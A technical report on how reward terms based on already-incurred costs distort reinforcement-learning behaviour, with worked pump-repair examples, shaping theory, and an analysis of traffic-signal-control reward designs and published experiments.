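# Already-incurred costs in reward functions: how they distort learned behaviour and how to find them

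## When a cost already paid can change a choice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. The reward function is the rule that calculates each reward. Its designer normally intends it to score an action's results, such as a finished delivery or a shorter queue.

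Some reward functions also contain *backward-looking terms*, whose size depends on something fixed before the current action, such as the time already elapsed or the money already spent. Such a term often measures a *sunk cost*, which is a cost already incurred that no available action can recover. The advice in economics textbooks is to ignore sunk costs when making decisions. Whether a learning program ignores them depends on where the term appears in the reward function.

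### One small task

Suppose a maintenance robot is working on a broken pump. At the start of each hour, it can repair the pump or scrap it. Each hour of repair costs 1 and has a 50% chance of fixing the pump. The job ends when the robot fixes the pump, which earns 6, or scraps it, which earns 1 for the metal.

The robot is the *agent*, and repairing and scrapping are its *actions*. The *state* is the part of the present situation that affects what happens next, here "broken", "running" or "scrapped". The *history* is the full record so far: broken, repair, still broken, repair, still broken. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one run of the job from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. Designers often shrink later rewards by multiplying them by a *discount factor*, γ (gamma), for each step of delay. Lecture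 slides from the University of Washington describe a γ close to 0 as "myopic" and a γ close to 1 as "far-sighted". The pump job is short, so γ = 1 is adequate here.

The *value* of a state under a policy is the average return from there on. The value of an action, usually written Q, is the average return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. An action's *advantage* is its value minus the value of the state. If the robot tosses a coin every hour to choose between repairing and scrapping the broken pump, the state has a value of 2, repairing has a value of 3 and scrapping has a value of 1, so repairing has an advantage of +1 and scrapping of −1. The best policy is to repair every time, which gives a value of 4, the prize of 6 less an average of two hours' work. This value is the same whether the robot has just arrived or has already failed ten times, because past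 failures don't change the next attempt's chance of success.

### Why a past term cannot alter the present choice

Now let the designer add a term $f(h_t)$ to the reward at step $t$, where $h_t$ is the history up to that step. The robot receives it whichever action it takes. The new value of an action is

$$Q'(h_t,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_t+f(h_t)+\gamma V(h_{t+1})\mid h_t,a\big]=Q(h_t,a)+f(h_t).$$

The expectation takes $h_t$ as given, so $f(h_t)$ is a constant and can be moved outside it. Every action's value therefore shifts by $f(h_t)$, and so does their average, which leaves the advantages and the best action unchanged. This holds however large the term is, so charging the robot a million for hours already worked would not change the comparison between repairing and scrapping.

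A decision at an earlier step $j$ is another matter. At that point the history up to $t$ does not exist yet, and the action at $j$ helps to write it:

$$Q'(h_j,a)=Q(h_j,a)+\gamma^{\,t-j}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h_t)\mid h_j,a\big].$$

The extra piece now varies with $a$ whenever the action affects $f$, or affects whether the episode lasts until $t$ at all. Seen from step $j$, the term is a future consequence like any other. If the designer adds such a term at every step, both effects occur together:

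$$Q'(h_t,a)=Q(h_t,a)+f(h_t)+\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^{k}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h_{t+k})\mid h_t,a\big],$$

with terms after the end of the episode counting as zero. Only $f(h_t)$ drops out of the comparison. The sum does not.

In the pump example, the sum can change the robot's choice. Suppose the designer, hoping for quick repairs, charges the robot 0.8 for every hour already worked, and applies this charge every hour on top of the ordinary cost. After three failed hours the charge is 2.4, whichever action the robot takes. But if the robot repairs and fails again, which happens half the time, it will be charged 3.2 in the next hour even if it then gives up. Repairing is therefore worth 2 − 2.4 + ½(1 − 3.2) = −1.5, and scrapping is worth 1 − 2.4 = −1.4. The 2.4 lowers both values equally and doesn't affect the gap of 0.1, so the robot scraps the pump because of the possible 3.2 charge in the next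 hour.

So the new best policy is to repair for three hours and then give up on a pump that is worth 4 to anyone who keeps going. A robot with γ = 0 would not make this mistake. It compares an immediate 2 for repairing with an immediate 1 for scrapping, finds the same charge on both, and repairs for ever. It takes a *far-sighted learner*, one that maximises the whole return and so takes account of charges its present actions will cause later, to go wrong here. (A robot with no view of the clock has a further problem, since it cannot fit its choices to a charge that depends on the hour.)

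### How such a term does harm

There is no standard classification of backward-looking terms. The grouping below is this report's own, based on the ways a reward can avoid the cancellation just proved. The pump arithmetic is also this report's own.

A cost already incurred can change a choice if the designer penalises the learner for it again at every step, as with the pump. Each step of delay then adds another penalty, usually a larger one. Ending the episode stops the penalties, so the learner has a reason to end it early, by any action that does so. A bonus that grows with elapsed time instead rewards delay.

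An already-incurred cost can also change a choice if it is charged only on certain actions. The proof assumed that $f(h_t)$ applies equally to every action, but a penalty for quitting or a deduction on finishing does not. Suppose the pump's casing has cracked, and the chance of success in each hour has dropped to one in ten. Carrying on to the end now brings an average penalty of 10 and a reward of 6, for a net loss of 4, while scrapping the pump still earns 1, so the robot should scrap it. Now add a penalty for scrapping equal to the hours already worked. After six hours, scrapping yields 1 − 6 = −5, which is worse than −4, so the robot will work another ten hours on average on a pump it ought to abandon. Unlike a person who commits the sunk-cost fallacy, the robot is choosing correctly given its reward function.

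Benchmarks commonly deduct from the reward for finishing a task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents on MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world navigation tasks, where the reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ 324) for reaching the goal and 0 for failing to reach it. The deduction is for steps already taken, but it applies only if the agent reaches the goal. Reaching the goal is always better than failing, because the reward is still 0.1 at the last permitted step. If the factor were 2 instead of 0.9, the reward for reaching the goal would be negative after step 162, and an agent that had not reached it by then would do better to avoid it.

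The past can also enter as a baseline, when the reward is a present result minus an earlier one. The earlier result is fixed at the moment of choice, so it cancels when options are compared. But today's result becomes tomorrow's baseline. Suppose the robot's daily reward is the number of pumps it repaired today minus the number it repaired yesterday. Over a thirty-day month, these rewards add up to the last day's number minus the number from the day before the month began. If that earlier number is zero, a robot that repairs five pumps every day earns a total of 5, and so does a robot that idles for twenty-nine days and repairs five pumps on the thirtieth.

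### Rewards earned before an action, in policy-gradient learning

People confuse backward-looking reward terms with rewards that simply arrived earlier. Every learning algorithm needs some way to handle rewards that came before the action it is adjusting. A short proof shows that the way policy-gradient methods, a large family of these algorithms, handle them is harmless.

These methods nudge the parameters of the policy in the direction that raises the expected return. In its simplest form the direction is

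$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,R(\tau)\Big],$$

where $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken at step $t$, and $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of the episode τ. The formula strengthens each action in proportion to everything the agent earned, including what it earned before that action. As the tutorial *Spinning Up* from OpenAI remarks, this "doesn't make much sense", since only later rewards bear on how good an action was.

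On average the earlier rewards do nothing. Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=\nabla 1=0.$$

A reward $r_{t'}$ that came before the action at step $t$ is a constant given the history up to $t$, so it factors out of the inner expectation, and the expectation that remains is zero. This argument fails for rewards that arrive after the action, because they carry information about the action, while earlier rewards add none beyond what the state already contains. OpenAI's *Extra Material* illustrates the difference with a morning choice between a jog and an early start at work, each with a probability of one half. The odds stay at 50-50 if we know what happened the day before, but learning that the person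 was at work early rules out the jog.

Leaving already-paid costs in the learning update adds noise. Suppose the coin-tossing robot has had three failed hours, and a single logistic parameter controls its probability of repair. The nudge to that parameter is +½ if the robot repairs and −½ if it scraps. Multiplying these by the reward of −3 for the units already spent gives −1.5 and +1.5. These terms average to zero, but every episode includes one of them, and the useful signal (the nudge times the advantage) is only ½. The learner therefore needs many episodes for the noise to average out.

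The remedy is to weight each action by its *reward-to-go*, the sum of rewards from that step onwards:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{t'\ge t} r_{t'}\Big].$$

Reward-to-go keeps the expected direction the same and removes the noise from earlier rewards. It does not remove the distortion from sunk costs, because it selects rewards by when they arrive, and a backward-looking term arrives late. The 3.2 penalty after the robot's fourth failure is part of the reward-to-go for the decision after the third failure and for every earlier decision, where it has the distorting effect worked out above.

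One can also subtract a baseline from the reward-to-go. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proved that the baseline can be any function of the states and actions that came before the action in question without biasing the gradient estimate. Stanford University's course notes on policy gradients likewise require that the baseline not depend on the sampled action. The usual baseline is the value of the state, and subtracting it leaves an estimate of the advantage. Schulman and colleagues note that using the advantage as the weight gives almost the lowest possible variance.

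Subtracting a function of the past is therefore safe inside the update for step $t$, where it affects only the action at $t$. Subtracting it from the reward is risky because it then becomes part of the return used to evaluate every earlier action.

### Potential-based shaping

A reward can include a function of the past without changing the best policy if the designer adds a second term to offset it. *Reward shaping* means adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a goal it would otherwise rarely reach. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, recounted in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards a destination and learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced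 well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that lacked a particular form, and showed that extra rewards of that form do not change the best policy.

The form is this. Choose any function Φ of the state, the *potential*, for instance minus the distance to the goal. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ add

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The second piece, $-\Phi(s)$, is a backward-looking term by definition, since $s$ is fixed before the agent acts. The first piece neutralises it. Summing the added rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, with discounting, gives

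$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The first two steps add $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$ and then $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ added on arriving in $s_1$ is subtracted on leaving it, and the same happens at every later intermediate state. This cancelling is called *telescoping*. It leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts, and $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$. If the second term vanishes, every policy's return from a given starting state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Starting the sum from any state $s$ gives $Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$ for every action. Values therefore shift but, as Schulman and colleagues point out, advantages do not change. This extends the result of the earlier proof to every step at once, because each later subtraction is offset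 by an amount added on arriving in that state.

In the pump example, let the potential be −0.8 for each hour already worked. Each failed hour then adds a single extra penalty of 0.8, and ending the job returns all of these penalties because a finished job has potential zero. After three failures, repairing has a value of 6.4 and scrapping has a value of 3.4. The difference is 3, the same as in the original task, where the values were 4 and 1, so the robot keeps repairing.

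### Where the cancellation can fail

Whether shaping changes the agent's choice depends on the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$. In a task that never ends, this term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, $T$ is finite and the term depends on where the agent finishes, which depends on its actions. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gave a counterexample in which an episode can end in two ways. One exit gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the exits are worth 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the exit with zero reward for any γ above 10/99, which covers practically every γ in use.

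He fixes this by setting the potential to zero at whatever state an episode ends in. His earlier fix, setting the last shaping reward to zero, is not enough because the same distortion can occur one step before the episode ends. This amends the 1999 treatment by Ng and colleagues, which dealt with the shaping rewards at goal states but not with the potential of those states. It is less clear what to do when an episode runs out of time. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the ordinary potential in that case; with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the leftover shaping term is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

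The γ in the shaping term also has to match the one in the return. If the shaping uses 0.99 and part of the training process sums rewards without discounting, each step leaves a residual of $-(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$. When the potential is minus the distance to the goal, this residual is a small bonus for being far from the goal, which the agent receives even while bumping into a wall.

The theorem has a converse, which people often overstate. Bahrpeyma states it carefully: no other form of added reward is safe for all possible dynamics of the environment. Many other forms may still be safe in a particular task. For example, if somebody took the pump away after three failed hours, the repeated charge of 0.8 per past hour would do no damage, because the robot would still try to repair the pump in each of those three hours.

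The most useful extension for backward-looking terms is to potentials that depend on more than the present state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces the state with the list of states visited so far, and the telescoping still works. Potentials that change with time also work, if the designer uses the version current when the agent leaves one state and the version current when it arrives at the next. Bahrpeyma adds the qualification that the guarantee then holds for a problem whose state includes whatever the potential depends on, such as the clock or the record of visits.

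### The same best policy, but not the same learning

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested what happens without the cancellation. Their agents had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through a single gap in a wall or in a strip of lava, seeing only a small window around themselves. Besides proper shaping with the straight-line distance, they tried a bonus that rewarded getting closer but gave no penalty for moving away, max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)). This bonus compares the agent's current state with its past one but counts only the gains. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and repeating this loop earns up to 0.118 ÷ (1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, in discounted reward, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task. With a full window, proper shaping based on the same distance did about as well on the wall task as no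 shaping, and both were nearly perfect. Twenty runs in two small mazes are limited evidence, but the loop calculation predicts the failure, and the same failure had already occurred with the bicycle.

Some of the properly shaped agents also did badly. Agents whose potential was based on the shortest walkable route learned the lava task faster than agents with no shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance did not speed up learning, and it more than doubled early deaths. In the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava, against 23% without shaping. This happened because the potential, which is negative before the goal, resets to zero when an episode ends. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava therefore gives an immediate reward of about +0.5, while the best step forward gives about +0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether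 the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy, but an untrained agent has not yet learned this.

On the wall task with a smaller window, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-route potential never learned, while every unshaped run learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the leftover bonus for standing far from the goal caused the failures, so they shifted the potential to turn that bonus into a penalty. Still, 2 of 10 runs failed, and the cause is unknown.

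## Elapsed time charged again at every step

A designer who wants an agent to hurry can subtract a fixed penalty from its reward at every step. If the penalty instead grows with elapsed time, like the one that made the pump robot give up, time already spent affects the agent's decisions. The growing penalty looks like a stricter version of the fixed one, and in code the two can differ by one variable name.

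### A price that rises with the clock

Suppose an agent earns a prize for finishing a job and can quit at any moment for nothing. With a charge of 1 per step, a job with $n$ steps left costs $n$, however long the agent has already spent on it. Now let each step cost the total time elapsed when that step ends. An agent at time $t$ pays $t+1$ for the next step, $t+2$ for the one after, and altogether

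$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(t+k)=nt+\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

The term $n(n+1)/2$ depends only on the steps remaining. The term $nt$ contains the sunk time, because every remaining step adds another penalty for all $t$ steps already taken.

An agent is three steps from a prize of 20, and the penalty for each step equals the total time elapsed. At $t=2$ the remaining penalties are 3 + 4 + 5 = 12, so the agent gains a net 8 by finishing. At $t=5$ they are 6 + 7 + 8 = 21, so it quits, even though the remaining work and the prize are the same. With a flat penalty of 1 per step, it would gain a net 17 by finishing from either time.

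The rising charge also discourages the agent from starting long jobs. The charges for a six-step job total 21 even if it starts at $t=0$, so a far-sighted learner declines it, although a flat charge would have left a gain of 14. For a five-step job, the charges total 15 if it starts at $t=0$, but starting one step later raises the total to 20 and leaves no gain.

Applying the charge at the start of each step moves the breaking point but does not remove it. The agent then incurs the first charge whether or not it quits, so that charge cancels, as in the earlier proof. As a result, the agent finishes at $t=5$ and quits only from $t=9$ onwards.

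A rising time penalty is less likely to distort behaviour if the agent cannot quit. When every plan takes a known number of steps, the shortest plan has the lowest total penalty, whether each step's penalty is flat or equals the number of steps elapsed. The two penalties can favour different plans when durations are uncertain. For example, one plan might always take 10 steps, while another takes either 1 or 17 with equal probability, for an average of 9. The flat penalty favours the second plan. The rising penalty totals 55 for the first plan and averages (1 + 153) ÷ 2 = 77 for the second, so the agent picks the first, which is slower on average.

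### One long wait and ten short ones

Traffic-signal control offers several direct comparisons of rewards with and without such charges. The agent runs the lights at a junction and decides every few seconds which direction gets a green. Its designer usually wants to cut drivers' waiting time. A common penalty adds up, at each decision, how long every queueing car has waited so far. A car's waiting drops out of this total when the car gets through.

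Under this penalty, a car that waits ten steps adds 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 to the total, while ten cars that wait one step each add only 10, although drivers lose ten steps in both cases. Nobody quits in this task, but the penalty for a car ends when it leaves, so the agent prioritises releasing the cars that have waited longest. Holding a car that has already waited nine steps for one more step adds the same penalty as holding ten newly arrived cars for one step. Some designers want long waits to count for more, for reasons of fairness discussed in a later section. The weighting is a mistake only if the designer thinks the agent is minimising average waiting time.

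Charging for the length of the queue at each step avoids the problem. The one long wait then costs 10 and so do the ten short ones. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, prove the general version. A queue of $q_t$ cars at time $t$ means that drivers lose $q_t$ units of time in that instant, so adding up the queue lengths counts each lost unit once. With $N$ cars, a road of length $l$ and a free-flow speed $\mu$, the average travel time is

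$$\bar T=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}q_t+\frac{l}{\mu}.$$

The proof sets γ = 1. With discounting, earlier waits count more than later ones, so the summed queue matches travel time only approximately. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that minimising the *average* queue minimises travel time, but this holds only if the period has a fixed length. Their period ends when the last car gets through, which depends on the lights. Without discounting, minimising the summed queue minimises travel time even when the period's length varies.

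### Delay carried over from other junctions

On a road with several junctions, a designer has to decide whether each car's waiting time resets at every junction. Suppose a car on the main road has already waited 60 seconds at earlier lights. If that time carries over, holding the car for one more five-second step adds a penalty of 65, while holding a car that has just come out of a side street adds 5. It takes thirteen such side-street cars to balance the one on the main road. Neither choice of green light can recover the 60 seconds, but the reward still favours main-road cars because main roads carry most of the traffic that has passed through other junctions.

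Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2025), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, leave out delay from previous junctions for this reason. Their reward at each junction is minus the sum of the cars' delays there, each divided by the largest delay expected. They trained seven controllers for a simulated stretch of North Avenue in Atlanta, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. Compared with the signal plans in use on the street, travel time along the avenue fell by 2% in the direction those plans favour and by 24% in the other. Delays on the cross streets also fell, which is consistent with the controllers giving side streets fair weight. But Kwesiga and colleagues did not train a version that kept the upstream delay, so we can't tell from the results how much excluding it contributed.

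Restarting the clock at each junction makes the total penalty depend on how the waiting is divided between junctions. Each step is still charged for all the time elapsed so far at that junction, so a driver who waits five steps at each of two junctions receives a penalty of 15 + 15 = 30, while a driver who waits ten steps at one of them receives a penalty of 55.

### The difference reward in SUMO-RL

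SUMO is an open-source traffic simulator, and SUMO-RL is a toolkit that turns it into a training environment. SUMO-RL's *Reward* page gives the default reward as the change in cumulative vehicle delay since the previous step. The toolkit's author and two colleagues write it out in Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2020), *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control*:

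$$r_t=W_t-W_{t+1},$$

where $W_t$ is the running total at decision $t$. Each car's waiting counts from the moment it enters a road leading to the junction, so upstream delay stays out. This difference reward is still in circulation. Hugging Face's *SUMO-RL Environment* keeps it as the default, and Usaid, Silaych and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control*, make it the base of the reward for a controller that they have yet to train.

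Taking differences in $W$ avoids penalising the same waiting at every step, but it also cancels the penalty when a car leaves, because $W$ then falls by the whole of that car's waiting. A car that waits ten steps brings ten rewards of −1 and then a reward of +10 as it drives off, so these rewards sum to zero.

What does that refund do to the best policy? None of the traffic papers discussed here works it out, but the derivation is short. Over an unending future with γ below 1,

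$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(W_t-W_{t+1})=W_0+\gamma\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tW_{t+1}-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tW_{t+1}=W_0+(1-\gamma)\Big(-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tW_{t+1}\Big).$$

The bracket at the end is the return of an agent penalised by the running total at every step. Because $W_0$ is fixed before the agent acts and $1-\gamma$ is positive, the two rewards rank all policies the same way. The equation holds only if $\gamma^tW_t$ shrinks to zero, which it does even if the waiting in a jammed queue keeps growing at a steady rate.

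Taking differences therefore doesn't change the extra weight on long waits. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for a ten-step wait is 51.8 under the running total and 0.518 under the difference reward, while the penalty for ten simultaneous one-step waits is 10 and 0.10. The difference reward makes both penalties 100 times smaller, so their ratio stays at 5.2.

The difference reward depends on discounting to teach the agent anything about waiting. If an episode stops after $T$ decisions, its return is

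$$W_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tW_{t+1}-\gamma^TW_T.$$

At γ = 1 the middle term vanishes and the sum telescopes to $W_0-W_T$. If the road is empty at the start and at the end, the return is zero, whether drivers waited for seconds or for an hour. (Had the designer used $W_t-\gamma W_{t+1}$, the exact form of potential-based shaping, the same indifference would hold at every γ over an unending future.)

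This can also mislead people who train with discounting. The sample training loop from Hugging Face prints the undiscounted sum of each episode's rewards. With the default reward and an empty road at the start, that sum is the negative of the accumulated waiting time of the cars still queueing at the end. A controller that kept every car waiting until the final minute and then cleared the road would get a perfect score.

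A simple repair is to keep the waiting time of cars that have left in the running total. The total then never falls, so a car's departure no longer cancels the earlier penalties for its waiting. The difference becomes minus the waiting added since the last decision, which is what the queue-length penalty measures.

The default can train a decent controller. Alegre and colleagues used it with γ = 0.99 on a simulated grid of 16 junctions, in runs lasting tens of thousands of time steps without a restart. The learned lights reduced total waiting on the grid to about 500 seconds, compared with about 2,200 for fixed timings. Under these conditions the reward does penalise waiting, though the experiment did not compare it with any other reward.

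### Two experiments with opposite results

Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, made such a comparison. They simulated a real four-arm junction in Greater Manchester, which they calibrated with three and a half months of sensor data. Their learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, with γ = 0.8. They trained it ten times on each reward, kept the best of the ten runs, and tested that one on 100 scenarios at each of three levels of traffic. These are the average waits in seconds for the rewards that come in pairs:

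| Reward | Low traffic | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue length | 6.59 | 8.97 | 16.21 |
| Change in queue length | 6.47 | 8.96 | 18.87 |
| Stopped time | 6.64 | 11.88 | 26.27 |
| Change in stopped time | 7.15 | 16.59 | 29.21 |
| Time lost | 6.79 | 9.23 | 15.84 |
| Change in time lost | 8.27 | 13.48 | 22.54 |

A reward for average speed, adjusted for demand, did best at every level of demand. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues concluded that rewards based on a change in delay, which seven earlier studies had used, were among the worst. In medium and heavy traffic, a reward based on the change in stopped time did worse than a conventional controller that extends the green light while cars keep arriving.

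Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, found the reverse. They also trained a deep Q-network, on a simulated two-phase junction, with γ = 0.99, three random seeds and episodes of 1,000 seconds. The average wait was 320.1 seconds with a penalty equal to waiting time and 4.4 seconds with a reward based on the change in waiting time. The latter was the best result, ahead of 9.3 seconds for queue length and 16.7 for their own speed-based reward. In a second test, with lorries, buses and motorcycles among the cars, the average wait was 296.2 seconds with the waiting-time penalty and 10.5 seconds with the reward based on change.

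The objective is unlikely to explain the gap between the two rewards in either paper, because the derivation above holds for any quantity in place of $W$, provided that both rewards use the same quantity. Taken at face value, the papers' results would mean that differencing is very harmful in one simulation and essential in the other.

The time-lost pair in Manchester meets that condition. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues define time lost as the delay cars have accumulated since the last action, compared with driving at the speed limit, so it is already an increment. The change in time lost is the previous increment minus the latest one. Neither is SUMO-RL's reward, but the two have the same best policy, so a difference in best policy cannot explain the gap between 15.84 and 22.54 seconds.

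The stopped-time pair is murkier. The description of the plain version refers to waiting since the last action, while the description of the differenced version refers to the junction's total. If one used increments and the other running totals, their best policies would differ, and the extra weight on long waits could explain part of the gap. (The results also contain what is almost certainly a copying error, since the row for demand-adjusted time lost repeats the queue-length row digit for digit.)

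In the experiment by Mundane and colleagues, the learner penalised for waiting time ended up with an average queue of 79.8 cars. The learner penalised for the change in waiting time ended up with 13.6, and each car waited far less. On any ordinary measure of waiting, the second learner's policy would earn much more under the first learner's own reward, but the first learner failed to find it.

It probably got stuck. Its average queue was 79.8, with a spread of 0.0 across the three seeds. Its average travel time was the shortest in the comparison, at 22.6 seconds, so that average must cover different cars from the average wait of 320 seconds. Most likely, one road had a green light nearly all the time and its cars passed through quickly, while the other road stayed full. This fits the number of cars served, which was 381, compared with 656 for the difference reward. The stated maximum green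 of 50 seconds should have prevented this, so either the simulation did not enforce that limit or something else jammed the junction. Max Pressure, a well-established rule that favours the roads with the most built-up traffic, also had an average wait of 323.6 seconds, and the number of cars it served varied greatly between seeds. An average wait near 320 seconds may therefore just be the result of a jam in this simulation.

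### What could cause the gaps

The term left over at the end of an episode, $\gamma^TW_T$, explains little. In Manchester, γ = 0.8 cuts the weight of an outcome to about 1% after twenty decisions, so the term is negligible for nearly all of a half-hour episode. With γ = 0.99 and 200 decisions, as in the experiment by Mundane and colleagues, its weight is 0.13 at the start and grows as the episode proceeds. But the term penalises cars left waiting at the end, which pushes the difference learner in the same direction as the rest of its reward. It could improve a policy slightly, but it could not reduce 320 seconds to 4.

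Measurement could matter more, because "waiting time" is ambiguous in SUMO itself. Erdmann and Bamazi (2020) distinguish two quantities in *WaintingTime*, an exchange on the simulator's mailing list. Waiting time resets to zero whenever a car starts moving. Accumulated waiting time is how long a car has stood still within a recent window, by default the last 100 seconds.

Either definition can distort a reward. With the resetting clock, lights that let a queue creep forward a few metres erase a minute of waiting per car, and the difference reward credits the whole minute although no car has got through. With the 100-second window, a car that has stood for 100 seconds stops adding to the total. The difference reward then gives no penalty for keeping it there, while the running-total reward still subtracts 100 at every step. If both rewards use the same clock, the derivation still applies and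 these flaws make both objectives worse together. They can make the objectives differ only if the rewards use different clocks. Mundane and colleagues never define their waiting time, so readers can't rule that out from the paper. Their signal timings match SUMO-RL's defaults, so they may have used that toolkit's definition.

That leaves the learning process, where the two experiments differ in ways that could well produce opposite results. One difference is the size of the rewards. If the penalty sums waiting time over all queueing cars, a jam of 80 cars that have each waited 320 seconds gives a reward of about −25,600 at every step, and at γ = 0.99 the network has to learn a value of around −2.6 million if the jam persists. In the same jam, the difference reward is about −400 per step, because each of the 80 cars waits five more seconds. Mundane and colleagues trained every reward with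 the same learning rate and network, and a setting that suits rewards in the hundreds can easily fail on rewards in the tens of thousands. Nobody seems to have tested this by multiplying the running-total penalty by $1-\gamma$, here 0.01, and training again. The rescaling leaves the best policy unchanged, so if the gap closed, scale was the cause.

In Manchester the undifferenced time-lost reward was already small because it covered only the delay since the last action, so differencing could help little, and it added a new kind of noise. An extension of the green lasts 0.6 seconds, while a change of lights takes much longer before the next decision. If a change takes ten seconds, ten standing cars lose 6 car-seconds during an extension and 100 during a change. The change-in-time-lost reward is then −94 for switching the lights and +94 for the next extension, even if the traffic is the same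 throughout. These swings nearly cancel over the long run, but the network still has to learn despite them. Queue length is measured at a single moment, so it does not depend on the length of the interval. That would explain why the change in queue length did about as well as queue length in light and medium traffic, while the two differenced delay rewards did badly.

In a related explanation, Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that delay and stopped time may do worse because they "encode information about previous timesteps", whereas queues and speeds describe a single moment. Their network received twelve seconds of road occupancy and the current phase of the lights as input. The network of Mundane and colleagues received the phase, the traffic density and the queues. Neither received how long the cars had been waiting, so part of each delay reward depended on past events that the network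 couldn't observe, and that part looked random. This problem also affects running totals, and can't by itself explain why differencing hurt in one case and helped in the other. The difference in scale could explain it, but that is a conjecture.

### Running totals alongside other terms

Many researchers avoid these problems by using queue length alone. The literature table in *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (2026) lists 13 studies that do so. The next most common choice is queue length plus waiting time, which five studies use.

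Zheng and colleagues tested whether the additions help, using one simulated junction with steady traffic. Queue length alone gave an average travel time of 31.66 seconds. Combinations that added average waiting time, the number of cars or delay gave between 33 and 40 seconds, and delay alone gave 105.57. This agrees with their proof, although steady traffic is the case the proof fits best. They also compared their method with an older one whose reward was a difference in cumulative delay. At the first of their real-world junctions, average travel time was 207.69 seconds with the older method and 73.61 with theirs. But the older method also used image inputs and a different learning algorithm, so the reward may explain little of the difference.

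In a more recent experiment, by contrast, penalising cumulative waiting time reduced delay. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, trained PPO controllers with γ = 0.995 for a simulated junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road. The full reward adds a bonus for cars served and subtracts the queue length and the cumulative waiting time. With the full reward, delay averaged 27.81 seconds. It rose to 30.67 seconds without the waiting term, 32.67 without the queue term, and 76.61 without either, which was worse than the 49.11 seconds under fixed timings.

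The controller with the 32.67-second delay was penalised only by a running total, yet it beat both fixed timings and a conventional adaptive controller, which had a delay of 41.88 seconds. A running-total penalty alone therefore does not guarantee a jam. Alsaqabi divided the waiting term by ten and clipped the reward to between −100 and 100, which limited its size, and gave the controller the cumulative waiting time as an input. The lights also changed in a fixed order, with greens of 15 to 60 seconds, so no road could stay at red indefinitely.

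Adding the running total to the queue length lowered average delay, which is odd because queue length should already measure delay. One possible reason is that the controller decides once per green phase. If the reward counts the queue only at that moment, it misses the waiting in between, and a controller that chooses longer phases is penalized less often. The running total would partly correct for this. The improvement may also be partly luck. The settings list the five random seeds as evaluation seeds, and results varied between them by less than 0.5%, which suggests that they reflect differences in traffic between tests more than differences between training runs.

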